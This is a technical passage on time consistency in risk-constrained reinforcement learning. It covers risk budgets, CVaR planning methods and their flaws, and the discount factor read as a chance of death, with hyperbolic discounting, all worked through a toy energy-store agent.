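More than one set of budgets can make the same plan consistent. In their paper on the lottery example, Chow and Pavone change the budget by as much as the plan's risk changes. When the energy-store agent falls from energy 2 to energy 1, the risk of always hunting rises from 1.2 to 11.1 per cent, so this rule raises the budget from 2 to 11.9 per cent. That is less than 18 per cent but still enough for the agent to continue.

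The dam study explains why carrying a budget restores consistency. In Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara's method, the budget varies from run to run, but its expected value stays constant. At the end, the budget must be at least 1 if the run has failed and at least 0 if it has not. This must hold with probability one, which turns the limit on a probability into a condition on every run, much like a survival constraint on the enlarged state.

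They compared this method with a fixed penalty for missing the target, which they had tuned to the dam's original starting level. From that level, both methods met the target in about 90 per cent of runs. They then started both in period 3 with the dam only a quarter full and a new 90 per cent target:

| Method | Runs that met the target | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 83.3% | 92.0 |
| Budget carried as a state | 90.2% | 87.7 |

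The right penalty depends on the starting water level as well as the target, so the old penalty was too low for the new start. The method with a budget had already computed an action for every combination of water level and target.

The drawback is a larger planning problem. The budget can take any value in a range, and at every step the agent has to choose a budget for each state it might reach next.

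### Larger states and linear penalties

The earlier *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) added much more to the state. Its agent tracks the probability distribution of its state, as seen from the start. After one failed hunt from energy 2, the energy-store agent would remember that it had a 90 per cent chance of being at energy 3 instead, and could use this to work out how much risk the original limit still allows.

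Wang and Gros use a similar function, which gives the probability that the agent has stayed safe so far and is now at each possible state. Both methods restore consistency, but with a continuous range of states, the agent has to track infinitely many numbers. The 2010 paper describes its equation as intractable in practice, and Wang and Gros illustrate theirs with a problem of only two steps.

Wang and Gros also examine whether a planner could keep the ordinary state and subtract a penalty that depends on the probability of failure. They show that step-by-step planning works if the penalty is linear in that probability, and suggest that it may work only then. The agent's present risk is the average of its risks at the next step, so a linear penalty on the present risk equals the average of the penalties on the next-step risks. The planner can therefore handle each next state separately.

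A hard limit of 2 per cent on risk is equivalent to a penalty that is zero up to 2 per cent and infinite above it. At energy 2, always hunting carries a risk of 1.2 per cent, so the penalty is zero. But the first hunt has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the agent at energy 1, where the risk is 11.1 per cent and the penalty is infinite. The average penalty after the first hunt is therefore infinite, and a planner that used this average would wrongly reject the plan.

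A linear penalty subtracts a fixed amount for death, which cannot hold an agent to a chosen level of risk, as an earlier section showed. It can also make the agent's plans inconsistent if the agent discounts rewards but not the penalty. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the undiscounted penalty is 150. At energy 1, a single hunt adds 15.7 to the energy-store agent's expected return and carries an expected penalty of 0.1 × 150 = 15, so the agent hunts. It plans not to hunt if it is back at energy 1 two steps later, because discounting reduces the gain from that hunt to 12.7 while the expected penalty stays at 15. When that time comes, the gain is 15.7 again, so the agent hunts.

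An agent that carries out its original plan needs much less memory. With the mixture of two policies that Schmid and colleagues use for runs of limited length, it only has to remember which policy it drew at the start and whether it has already failed. It needs to know its risk budget only if it plans again.

### Imposing the limit at every state

A designer can also require the plan to satisfy the original limit from every state it might reach. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) develops this approach for agents that cannot observe their state directly and rely on their history of observations. In an example from the paper, two plans have an expected cost of 5, exactly the limit, and expected rewards of 12 and 10. After one history, the agent cannot tell that the better plan's action is optimal without knowing that the plan incurs a cost of only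 2 after another history. If the limit applies at every history, the agent's choice no longer depends on what might have happened after other histories.

A limit applied at every state can be much stricter than the designer intended. If the energy-store agent cannot choose at random, a 2 per cent limit forbids it from ever hunting at energy 1, so it never dies. Any limit below 10 per cent has the same effect as a complete ban on risking death.

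The limit may also be impossible to satisfy. If the energy-store agent can only hunt, its risk at energy 1 is 11.1 per cent. No plan then satisfies a 2 per cent limit at every state, even if the agent starts at energy 50 and has almost no chance of ever falling to energy 1.

### Fault or proper accounting

People disagree about whether inconsistency is a fault. In *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, Osogami and Morimura regard consistency as a minimal requirement for rational decisions. They show that an agent that switches to the newly optimal plan at every state can be certain to do worse than it would have under some other plan.

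To see how, suppose that the player in the lottery example can squander the winnings only by paying a non-refundable deposit before the draw, and that paying it reduces enjoyment by 1 unit. The deposit is worthwhile, because squandering after a win raises average enjoyment from 12 to 14. But a winner who then applies a fresh 30 per cent limit has to save. The deposit is therefore wasted whether the player wins or loses, and the player would have been better off not paying it.

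Shapiro (2009), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, argues that the best decision at any state should not depend on states that can no longer happen. By this standard, the agent at y in Haviv's example should ignore the part of the world it has avoided. Planning afresh meets this standard in a single decision, but it also leads to the wasted deposit. To avoid both problems, a designer has to change the constraint, for example by imposing it at every state.

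Chow and Pavone call inconsistent behaviour irrational, and they give an example with a limit on the variance of total cost. An agent first pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. It can then pay 10 in either case, for a total of 10 or 20 and a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent has to pay 20 after first paying 0, wasting 10 units so that the total is always 20. A limit on the probability of death gives the agent no reason to waste money this way, because doing so does not by itself make it safer.

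Chong and colleagues, however, point out that the principle of optimality requires the rest of a plan to be optimal, but not necessarily for the original problem. An agent that has used part of an allowance can rationally take into account that it has less left. Carpentier and colleagues (2010) likewise call it naive to keep the same limit for every later problem, since the agent's view of the constraint may change over time.

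Which side is right depends on what the limit is for. Suppose a company runs 1,000 energy-store agents, starting at energy 2, and wants no more than about 20 to die. Around 111 will fall to energy 1, and if they keep hunting, about 12 will die. The agents that never fall that low are real machines, and their safety counts towards the total. For this company, 18 per cent is the right budget at energy 1, and an agent that reimposed 2 per cent there would give up reward for no reason.

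If an owner's only agent is at energy 1, however, the runs in which it did better did not happen. The owner could still hold it to the original plan, having accepted a 1.2 per cent risk knowing how that risk was spread. But an owner who wanted the agent's risk never to exceed 2 per cent should have imposed that limit at every state from the beginning, and accepted that the agent would then never hunt at energy 1.

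## Why CVaR of return resists step-by-step planning

An agent that maximises CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of runs, can also abandon its own plan halfway. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show this with a small decision tree and α = 0.1. At the start, the agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or take a chance. If it takes the chance, it receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise arrives at state B, where it chooses again:

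| Choice at B | Outcome | CVaR of the whole run, seen from the start | CVaR seen from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 0 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 1 with probability 0.9, −2 with probability 0.1 | 0.7 | −2 |

Seen from the start, the worst tenth of runs are those that pass through B. Gambling there returns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the agent applies the same level of 0.1 again when it reaches B, it considers only the worst tenth of outcomes from there, which is the loss of 2, so it plays safe.

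Expected return does not have this problem, because the average over all runs is an average of the averages from each next state. CVaRs cannot be combined this way. If B offered a certain loss of 2 instead of the gamble, the CVaR at B would still be −2, but the CVaR of the whole run would fall from 0.7 to −2. The CVaR at B is therefore not enough to calculate the CVaR of the whole run.

CVaR belongs to a family of risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and are "coherent", meaning they satisfy four standard axioms. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, note that only two members of this family, the expected value and the worst case, can be built up step by step from measures of the same kind. These are the two extremes of CVaR.

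### Keeping count of the return

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula offers a way around the problem, because for a fixed target ν the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, use this to turn the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a variable x for the amount the agent still needs to reach its target. For an undiscounted run of N steps from state s₀, the method is:

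1. With no steps left, set J₀(s, x) = max(x, 0).
2. Work backwards with Jₙ(s, x) = minₐ E[Jₙ₋₁(S′, x − R) | s, a], where R is the reward for the step.
3. Choose the target ν that maximises ν − J_N(s₀, ν)/α.
4. Start the run with x = ν. At each step, take the action that achieves the minimum, then subtract the reward from x.

In the tree, 1 is one of the best targets. At B, gambling leaves an expected shortfall of 0.3 and playing safe leaves 1, so the agent gambles. It reaches B one time in ten, so the expected shortfall from the start is 0.03 and the CVaR is 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7. Gambling is still better when the agent arrives at B with x = 1. The agent stays consistent as long as it keeps the target it chose at the start, which is a form of precommitment. An agent that chose a new target at B would play safe.

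The drawback is that x can take any value in a range, which may be very wide in a long run. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (Miller and Yang, 2015) avoids the extra variable when only the final state matters, such as an investor's final wealth. It solves an ordinary control problem for one target at a time and searches for the best target by gradient descent.

Ni and Lai use the method for an agent that learns its rewards from human comparisons, some of which an adversary has reversed. An error in the estimated reward matters more if it affects the worst runs, because CVaR gives those runs extra weight.

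### Tracking a changing risk level

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, keep track of the risk level instead of the return. Their method starts from a formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy. If the agent receives its reward only at the end of the run, the formula is

CVaR_α(G | s) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) CVaR_αξ(s′)(G | s′)

The sum is over possible next states s′. Each weight ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/α, and the weights average 1. The risk level changes from α to αξ(s′) when the agent moves to s′. In the tree, the minimum is reached with a weight of 10 on B and 0 on the lucky outcome. The risk level at B is therefore 0.1 × 10 = 1, where CVaR equals the expected value, and the formula gives the correct answer of 0.7.

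Chow and colleagues also interpret the weights as errors in the agent's model of the world. CVaR is then the expected return under the worst errors that a fixed budget allows.

To find the best policy, they let the agent choose the best action for each combination of state and risk level. The resulting equation looks like an ordinary Bellman equation, and a risk level is easier to handle on a computer than a running return because it always lies between 0 and 1. Many later papers adopted the method. But Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the method can give the wrong answer however finely the risk levels are divided.

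In their counterexample, α is 0.5, and a fair coin sends the agent to state 1 or state 2. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

- **Taking 0:** half of all runs return 0 and half return 10, so the CVaR is 0.
- **Gambling:** the worst half of runs consists of the 20 per cent that lose 50 and another 30 per cent that return 10. The CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

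The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method of Chow and colleagues reports 4.

To see where the 4 comes from, let w be the share of the tail's weight that falls on state 1, which in this example is also the risk level there. Taking 0 is worth 10(1 − w), and gambling is worth 90w − 50 when w is at least 0.4. The method picks the w that minimizes the better of these two values, which is 0.6, where both equal 4. This lets the agent choose its action after seeing w, but CVaR is computed by fixing the policy first and then using the worst w for it, which is 1 if the agent takes 0 and 0.4 if it gambles. Chow and colleagues had assumed that this order made no difference.

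The error can affect the agent's behaviour as well as the reported value. At w = 0.6, the method rates the two actions equally, so the agent may choose the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14.

Hau and colleagues show that the formula is still correct for evaluating a policy that ignores the risk level. Methods that track the running return are also unaffected. A similar decomposition works for value-at-risk because it maximises over risk levels instead of minimising, and the order of two maximisations does not matter.

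Godbout and Durand trace the failure to policies whose actions depend on the risk level. In the counterexample, the method's policy gambles in state 1 only if the level is above 0.6. If it arrives there at exactly 0.6, it takes 0. The worst half of runs then consists of all the runs through state 1, which corresponds to a level of 1, but at that level the policy would have gambled. No level in state 1 is consistent with both the action and the tail that results from it. Godbout and Durand prove that the method values a policy correctly only if every state the policy reaches can be given a level that avoids this contradiction. Otherwise, the value is too high.

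Researchers had also hoped that a single policy based on the state and risk level would work for every starting α. Godbout and Durand rule this out with a version of the example that has three actions in state 1. The best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach state 1 with a risk level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

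They describe the running-return method as having the same limitation. But its table of expected shortfalls does not depend on α, so a designer who computes Jₙ for every x can reuse the table for any α and only has to choose a new target.

### Applying CVaR afresh at every step

A designer can also give up on the CVaR of the whole run and apply CVaR separately at each step:

V(s) = maxₐ CVaR_α(R + γV(S′) | s, a)

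Nested CVaR is time consistent because the value of each state depends only on the values of the next states, as in the ordinary Bellman equation. But applying CVaR at every step compounds the risk aversion.

Gagne and Dayan demonstrate this by adding a remote danger to their tree. Whatever the agent chooses at B, it can now lose 5, but only if three more events occur, each with a probability of 0.1. From the start, the chance of this loss is 1 in 10,000. A nested agent with α = 0.1 considers only the worst tenth of outcomes at each stage, so at the start it treats the loss of 5 as certain and prefers the certain loss of 4.

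Under nested CVaR, the energy-store agent plans as if a hunt failed with probability 0.1/α instead of 0.1, or with probability 1 if α is below 0.1. With α = 0.2, it plans as if half of all hunts failed, and at that rate an agent that always hunts is certain to die eventually.

With α = 0.1, it plans as if every hunt failed. Suppose it starts at energy 5 and has ten undiscounted steps, with no penalty for death. It values its best plan at 20, from five hunts and five steps of steady feeding. But always hunting returns 30 in all but about 2 in 100,000 runs, so the CVaR of always hunting at level 0.1 is almost exactly 30.

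The figure of 20 is the expected return if hunts were ten times as likely to fail, not the average over the worst tenth of runs. It is useful to a designer who suspects that the model is that badly wrong at every step, but a designer can learn little from it about the risk of the whole run under the original model.

Time consistency alone is not a strong argument for nested CVaR either. Shapiro and Li show that, under mild conditions, a designer can construct step-by-step risk measures that make a given policy time consistent. The main condition is that no other policy is uniformly better.

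### A comparison in hedging

Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, compared nested CVaR with CVaR of the final result in a simulated market. A trader sells a one-year option on a basket of four American bank stocks for about $12, then buys and sells the stocks every day to offset the risk. Zhang and Godin trained one agent to minimise the average of the worst 5 per cent of final losses. They trained six others with nested CVaR at the same level, using a different training formula for each. They then measured the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses over several periods:

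| Period | Agent trained on the final result | Nested agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $4.16 | $4.84 to $5.37 |
| 6 months | $4.35 | $3.64 to $3.98 |
| 2 months | $4.63 | $3.58 to $3.68 |

As expected, the agent trained on the final result did better over the full year. It generally held more stock. The average gains on that stock cushioned it against losses at the end of the year, but the larger holding made its wealth more volatile along the way. The nested agents avoided this volatility and did better over the shorter periods.

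Zhang and Godin see this as a reason to use time-consistent objectives. But the comparison did not include an agent trained to minimise CVaR over two months, which might have done better still. The nested agents' estimates of their own risk were 6.6 to 8.4 times the other agent's CVaR over the year, so a trader could not use them as forecasts of the year's worst losses.

### Agents that cannot commit

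Precommitment requires an agent to stick to its original target, but some agents will always reconsider. Such an agent can still predict what it will do later. In an equilibrium policy, the agent treats its present and future selves as players in a game, and no self can do better by changing only its own action.

Suppose the agent in the original tree, without the remote danger, can also take a guaranteed return of 0.5 at the start. An agent that plans to gamble at B expects a CVaR of 0.7, so it turns down the 0.5. If it then changes its mind at B and plays safe, its CVaR is only 0. An equilibrium agent foresees this switch and takes the 0.5. It does better than an agent that fails to predict its own behaviour, but worse than one that can commit to gambling.

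Finding an equilibrium is harder than finding an optimal policy. The usual method improves a policy repeatedly, but a change that helps the present self can make things worse for another self. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (Huang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves that repeated updating can still converge to an equilibrium exponentially fast. The result covers a broad class of problems in which the agent receives extra reward for acting randomly and can influence how the state moves on average but not its volatility. The paper does not deal specifically with CVaR.

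It is not clear which of these approaches people follow. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a two-stage task and found that a CVaR model described about 40 per cent of them better than one based on averages. But the task was too simple to show whether people precommit, reconsider or use something like nested CVaR.

### Death after good or bad luck

A precommitted CVaR agent may take risks after good luck that it would have refused at the start. Once its total return reaches the target, x is zero or less. If later rewards cannot be negative and death carries no penalty, nothing after that point can cause a shortfall. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) proves more generally that an agent can switch to any policy whose total return is certain to be no worse than the value-at-risk without changing its CVaR.

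CVaR then does not distinguish between such policies. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proposes choosing the one with the best expected result. It reports that this improved average results in every test without worsening CVaR, but notes that the agent may act more aggressively. For the energy-store agent, acting more aggressively can mean risking death.

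Suppose this agent starts at energy 1 with ten undiscounted steps, α = 0.05 and a death penalty of 5. Feeding steadily at every step returns 10. Any plan that includes a hunt has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in death with a return of 7 or less, so the agent never hunts.

Suppose the agent has an even chance of finding a prize before its first step, and the prize gives 20 units of reward but no energy. If it finds nothing, it feeds steadily and gets a return of 10. These runs make up the tail, so the target is 10. If it finds the prize, even dying on the first hunt leaves it with 20 + 3 − 5 = 18. Hunting at every step then raises its expected return without lowering its CVaR, so it hunts, with an 11 per cent chance of dying. If it had applied CVaR afresh after finding the prize, it would not have hunted.

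A risk of death does not count against the agent in this way whenever its total at death, after subtracting the penalty, would still be at least ν. To prevent this, the penalty must be larger than the amount by which the total before the penalty exceeds ν. In the example, a penalty above 13 stops the agent from hunting at the first step. But its total grows as it feeds, so with a penalty of 20 it feeds steadily for seven steps and then hunts for the last three. A penalty above 22 stops it from hunting at all.

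A designer can choose a sufficient penalty without knowing the target. If some policy guarantees survival and a return of at least g, the target cannot be lower than g. A penalty larger than the highest possible return minus g therefore puts the return of every run that ends in death below the target. An agent that has already reached its target and can stay safe will then refuse any risk of death. In the example, this rule requires a penalty above 50 − 10 = 40, which is more than necessary. The required penalty can also grow with the length of the run, because a longer run lets the agent get further ahead of its target.

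Bad luck can also make a precommitted agent less cautious. In a simulation by Gagne and Dayan, an agent on a grid can leave on the right for a reward of 3 or quit on the left for a loss of 2. It sometimes slips downwards, towards a lava pit that costs it 15, and it slips twice as often when moving right. With α = 0.18, the agents behaved as follows:

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Precommitted CVaR | Heads for the goal from every square, even beside the lava |
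| CVaR applied afresh to the remaining return | Sets out for the goal but turns back after slipping |
| Nested CVaR | Quits from the start |

An agent that started beside the lava with α = 0.18 would quit. The precommitted agent keeps going because, viewed from the start, the runs that reach the squares beside the lava belong to the tail, and heading for the goal improves the tail's average. In the extreme case, every remaining run is in the tail and the agent maximises expected return. A penalty that exceeds the agent's lead over its target is then no longer enough to stop it, and the penalty must be as large as one that would stop a risk-neutral agent.

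## The discount factor as a constant chance of death

The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, and a constant chance of death has the same effect. Suppose an agent values all rewards equally but has a fixed chance of 1 − γ of dying after each step. If it maximises expected return, it will make the same choices as an agent that discounts by γ and never dies. Discounting therefore takes account of survival only in a narrow sense, because the agent cannot do anything about this kind of death.

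### Why the two totals agree

Suppose that the agent always collects its first reward and then survives each step with probability γ, whatever it does. Let N be the number of rewards it collects before it dies. To collect the reward at step k, it has to survive k − 1 times, so

P(N ≥ k) = γᵏ⁻¹

Survival does not depend on the agent's states or actions, so step k contributes this probability times the average reward at that step. For bounded rewards, adding up the steps gives

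E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N] = E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …

The right-hand side is the expected discounted return of an agent that never dies. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives this identity for runs whose length follows a geometric distribution, as N does here.

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, used a chance of stopping instead of a discount factor. Two players move from state to state, and at each step one pays the other. As Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, every pair of moves has some chance of ending the game. If the smallest such chance is q and no payment is larger than M, the expected total is at most

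M + (1 − q)M + (1 − q)²M + … = M/q

If each payment is at most 3 and the game has at least a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each one, the expected total cannot exceed 30. Shapley let the chance of stopping vary with the state and the players' moves, which a single γ cannot do. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966) later dealt with games that never end.

Economists came to the idea by studying life insurance. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, weighted a consumer's enjoyment of future spending by the chance of being alive, and used a separate weight for impatience. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* leaves out impatience, so the only discounting comes from survival probabilities.

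### Equal averages, different risks

The identity holds only for expected values. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9:

| | Discounted return, no death | Undiscounted return until death |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 9.5 |
| Chance of a return below 10 | 0% | 61% |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

The last figure is 1 because one run in ten ends after the first reward. This difference can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent could instead take a reward of 2 at once and nothing afterwards. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.1 would refuse if γ only discounts its rewards, since 10 is more than 2, but would accept if 1 − γ is a real chance of death, since 2 is more than 1.

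A real chance of death affects survival constraints even more, because a constant hazard makes eventual death certain and leaves the viability kernel empty. A designer who combines γ with any of these criteria therefore has to say whether γ represents a real chance of death.

### A danger the agent cannot avoid

Dewanto and Gallagher suggest that a constant hazard might fit failures such as somebody shutting down a robot or bad weather causing an engine to fail. They warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the chance of termination depends on the agent's state or actions. A hazard that is the same for every action gives the agent no reason to choose a safer action.

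A constant hazard can even make the agent less careful about other dangers, because an agent that is likely to die soon anyway has less future reward to lose. Suppose it earns 1 per step and can collect a one-off bonus by taking a 10 per cent risk of death. With γ = 0.9, its future after the present step is worth 9, so it accepts the risk for any bonus above 0.9. With γ = 0.99, its future is worth 99, and the bonus has to exceed 9.9.

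To give the agent a reason to avoid danger, the modeller can let the discount factor depend on the state and action. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for action a in state s, and let h(s, a) be the probability that the action kills the agent. If death has a value of 0, only the surviving runs contribute future reward, and the Bellman equation becomes

V⋆(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ(1 − h(s, a)) E[V⋆(S′) | s, a, alive] }

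This has the same form as ordinary discounting, with the discount factor

Γ(s, a) = γ(1 − h(s, a))

The model no longer needs a death state. Each Γ multiplies all later rewards, so a dangerous action lowers the value of everything that follows it.

For the energy-store agent with γ = 0.9, Γ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when it hunts at energy 1 and 0.9 in every other case. Being at energy 2 is worth 29.7 to an agent that always hunts. Hunting at energy 1 is therefore worth 3 + 0.81 × 29.7, or 27.1, the same as in the model with a death state. The danger lowers this value by 0.09 × 29.7, or about 2.7.

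The hazard cannot always replace γ. If γ = 1, steady feeding has a Γ of 1, and its total reward is infinite. Shapley avoided this by requiring some chance of stopping after every move.

### When the sign of rewards matters

The identity also assumes that death has a value of 0, but with a constant hazard this doesn't affect which policy is best. If death carried a penalty D, every policy would eventually incur it in full. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* that adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it raises the value of all policies equally.

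This changes if the agent can influence the hazard. A dangerous action has a smaller Γ, which shrinks all later losses when rewards are negative. This is why the agents with negative rewards studied by Martin, Everitt and Hutter prefer to die.

A modeller who wants to give death a different value can subtract the expected penalty from the reward. The reward for hunting at energy 1 is then 3 − 0.09D instead of 3, and Γ stays at 0.81.

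### When the hazard is unknown

In continuous time, an agent with constant hazard λ survives until time t with probability exp(−λt), so γ = exp(−λ) per unit of time. If the designer knows that the hazard is constant but not how large it is, the chance of survival is the average of exp(−λt) over the possible values of λ, weighted by how likely each value is.

Peter Sozou worked out this average in 1998. For an exponential prior with mean k, it is

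∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs over all λ from 0 upwards. This is hyperbolic discounting. Other priors give other curves. If λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and k, for example, the discount is (1 − exp(−kt))/(kt).

Hyperbolic discounting falls more slowly than exponential discounting because survival is evidence that the hazard is low. By Bayes's rule, an agent that has survived until time t should multiply its prior by exp(−λt), which gives an exponential distribution with mean k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.1, the figures are:

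| Time | Chance of survival, hazard known to be 0.1 | Chance of survival, hazard uncertain | Survivor's estimate of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 37% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 40 | 1.8% | 20% | 0.02 |
| 90 | 0.01% | 10% | 0.01 |

The agent with the uncertain hazard has a 50% chance of dying by time 10, but its expected lifetime is infinite because the prior includes hazards arbitrarily close to zero. A reward of 1 per step forever would therefore have infinite value. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, avoid this by considering only problems where the total value is finite.

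### Whether uncertainty explains changes of mind

Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes the choices of people and many animals better than exponential discounting. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today. If the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days, many would wait the extra day.

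An uncertain hazard can explain why people answer these two questions differently, but not why somebody who planned to wait would change their mind when day 365 arrived. Suppose an agent with k = 0.1 can have 10 units of reward at time 90 or 15 at time 100. At the start, these are worth 10/10 = 1 and 15/11 = 1.36, so it plans to wait. If the agent has learned from surviving to time 90, it now estimates the hazard at 0.01 and its chance of living another ten units of time at 10/11. Waiting is worth 15 × 10/11 = 13.6, so it keeps to its plan. If it went back to its original prior instead, it would value waiting at only 7.5 and would take the 10.

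Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, also conclude that Sozou's model cannot explain such changes of mind. They argue that it predicts the opposite, an agent that becomes more determined to wait as its estimate of the hazard falls. But the agent's preference between the two dates should not change at all. The choice matters only if the agent is still alive at time 90, so the agent already allowed for the lower estimate when it made its original plan.

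Their own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can wait for raspberries or for blackberries, which have more calories but will probably ripen later. Either fruit might ripen early. As time passes and neither does, early ripening becomes less likely, and this lowers the value of the blackberries more because they are the larger reward. The bird may therefore start by waiting for blackberries and later do better by switching to raspberries.

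### Learning with an uncertain hazard

Hyperbolic discounting does not fit the ordinary Bellman equation, because the ratio between the weights of successive rewards changes with time. But a hyperbolic discount is a weighted average of exponential discounts γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1, so in 2019 Fedus and colleagues trained an agent to estimate values for many discount factors at once and combined the estimates to approximate the hyperbolic value.

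They first tested this in a simple environment called Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among paths. Path i takes i² steps and pays i at the end. In each run, the agent faces a constant hazard drawn at random from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05. The true value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²), which is highest for paths 4 and 5, at 2.22. Fedus and colleagues measured how far each method's estimates were from the true values:

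| Discounting | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic with the correct k, 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Hyperbolic with k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| Hyperbolic with k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| Hyperbolic with k = 0.2 | 1.281 |
| Best single discount factor tested, γ = 0.975 | 0.566 |

The advantage of the hyperbolic estimates depended on knowing the distribution of hazards. When k was set to half its true value, they were worse than the estimates from the best single discount factor. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.235 and 0.266. The best single discount factor also led the agent to a best path, so its errors would have mattered only if the agent had faced different choices.

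Fedus and colleagues then added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong agent for playing Atari video games. The new agent did better than Rainbow on 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned the same values and acted on only one discount factor did nearly as well, so the improvement came mostly from learning over several time horizons at once. These games are a weak test of the theory about hazards because they are stable and repetitive.

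In *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, Ali (2023) describes later tests on randomly generated levels that the agents had not seen in training, where the hazard is less certain. In one set of tests, agents that learned with hyperbolic discounting outperformed standard agents. In another, learning over several horizons was not enough by itself, and performance also depended on how the agent discounted when choosing actions.

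Ali also proposes estimating the hazard from how long agents survive and setting γ to match. This could work for dangers outside the agent's control, but for other dangers the estimate depends on how the agent behaved during data collection. For example, an energy-store agent that only feeds steadily never dies, so its estimated hazard would be zero, even though one hunt in ten at energy 1 is fatal. To compare steady feeding with hunting, a designer needs a separate hazard for each state and action.

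### Other reasons to discount

Many reasons for discounting don't involve death. A person may prefer to have a reward sooner, or could invest it and earn interest. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of 11 per cent per step. The reward may also disappear while the agent lives on. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of an animal whose food store is raided and a lender whose debtor defaults.

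An observer can't tell from the choices of an agent that maximises expected return whether it discounts because of impatience or a chance of death. If the agent survives each step with probability 0.96 and impatience multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9375 per step of delay, the agent makes the same choices as one that is certain to survive and has a γ of 0.9. The difference matters to a designer who wants to limit the risk of death, because impatience doesn't add to that risk.

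Designers often discount for mathematical convenience. Discounting keeps total reward finite when a task never ends, and it makes the best policy easier to compute. Each update with the Bellman equation multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most γ, so reducing the error tenfold takes at most 22 updates with γ = 0.9 and 230 with γ = 0.99. Discounting also makes estimates from random runs less variable, but it adds some bias. If γ = 0.99 were read literally as a 1% chance of death at each decision, a robot that makes 50 decisions a second would have a life expectancy of two seconds.

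If γ is only a convenience, its exact value shouldn't matter as long as it is high enough. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every γ above a certain level. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. For example, an agent that can have 1 unit of reward now or 2 units five steps later should wait whenever γ is above about 0.87. With γ = 0.8, it takes the 1 unit now. This is the right choice if the agent has a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step, but a mistake if the designer chose 0.8 only to speed up the computation. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the required level is hard to find in practice.

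A designer with little data may also lower γ to make the agent rely less on long chains of uncertain predictions. This is a form of regularisation, which limits how closely a model follows noisy data. Rathnam and colleagues show that lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is like adding a 9.1 per cent chance of death at every step. But they prove that the best policy would be the same if the agent instead had that chance of moving to a random state, as long as the probability of landing in each state did not depend on its current state or action. In both cases, the event has the same effect on the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. An observer therefore can't tell from an agent's best policy whether a lower γ stands for death or for a random move.

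This kind of regularisation is equivalent to adding more imaginary observations to actions the agent has tried more often. In the same example, an action tried 20 times gets 2 imaginary observations, and one tried 200 times gets 20. A designer would usually want the strongest correction where data are scarce, so Rathnam and colleagues adjust the amount of regularisation separately for each state and action.

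### The case for a variable discount factor

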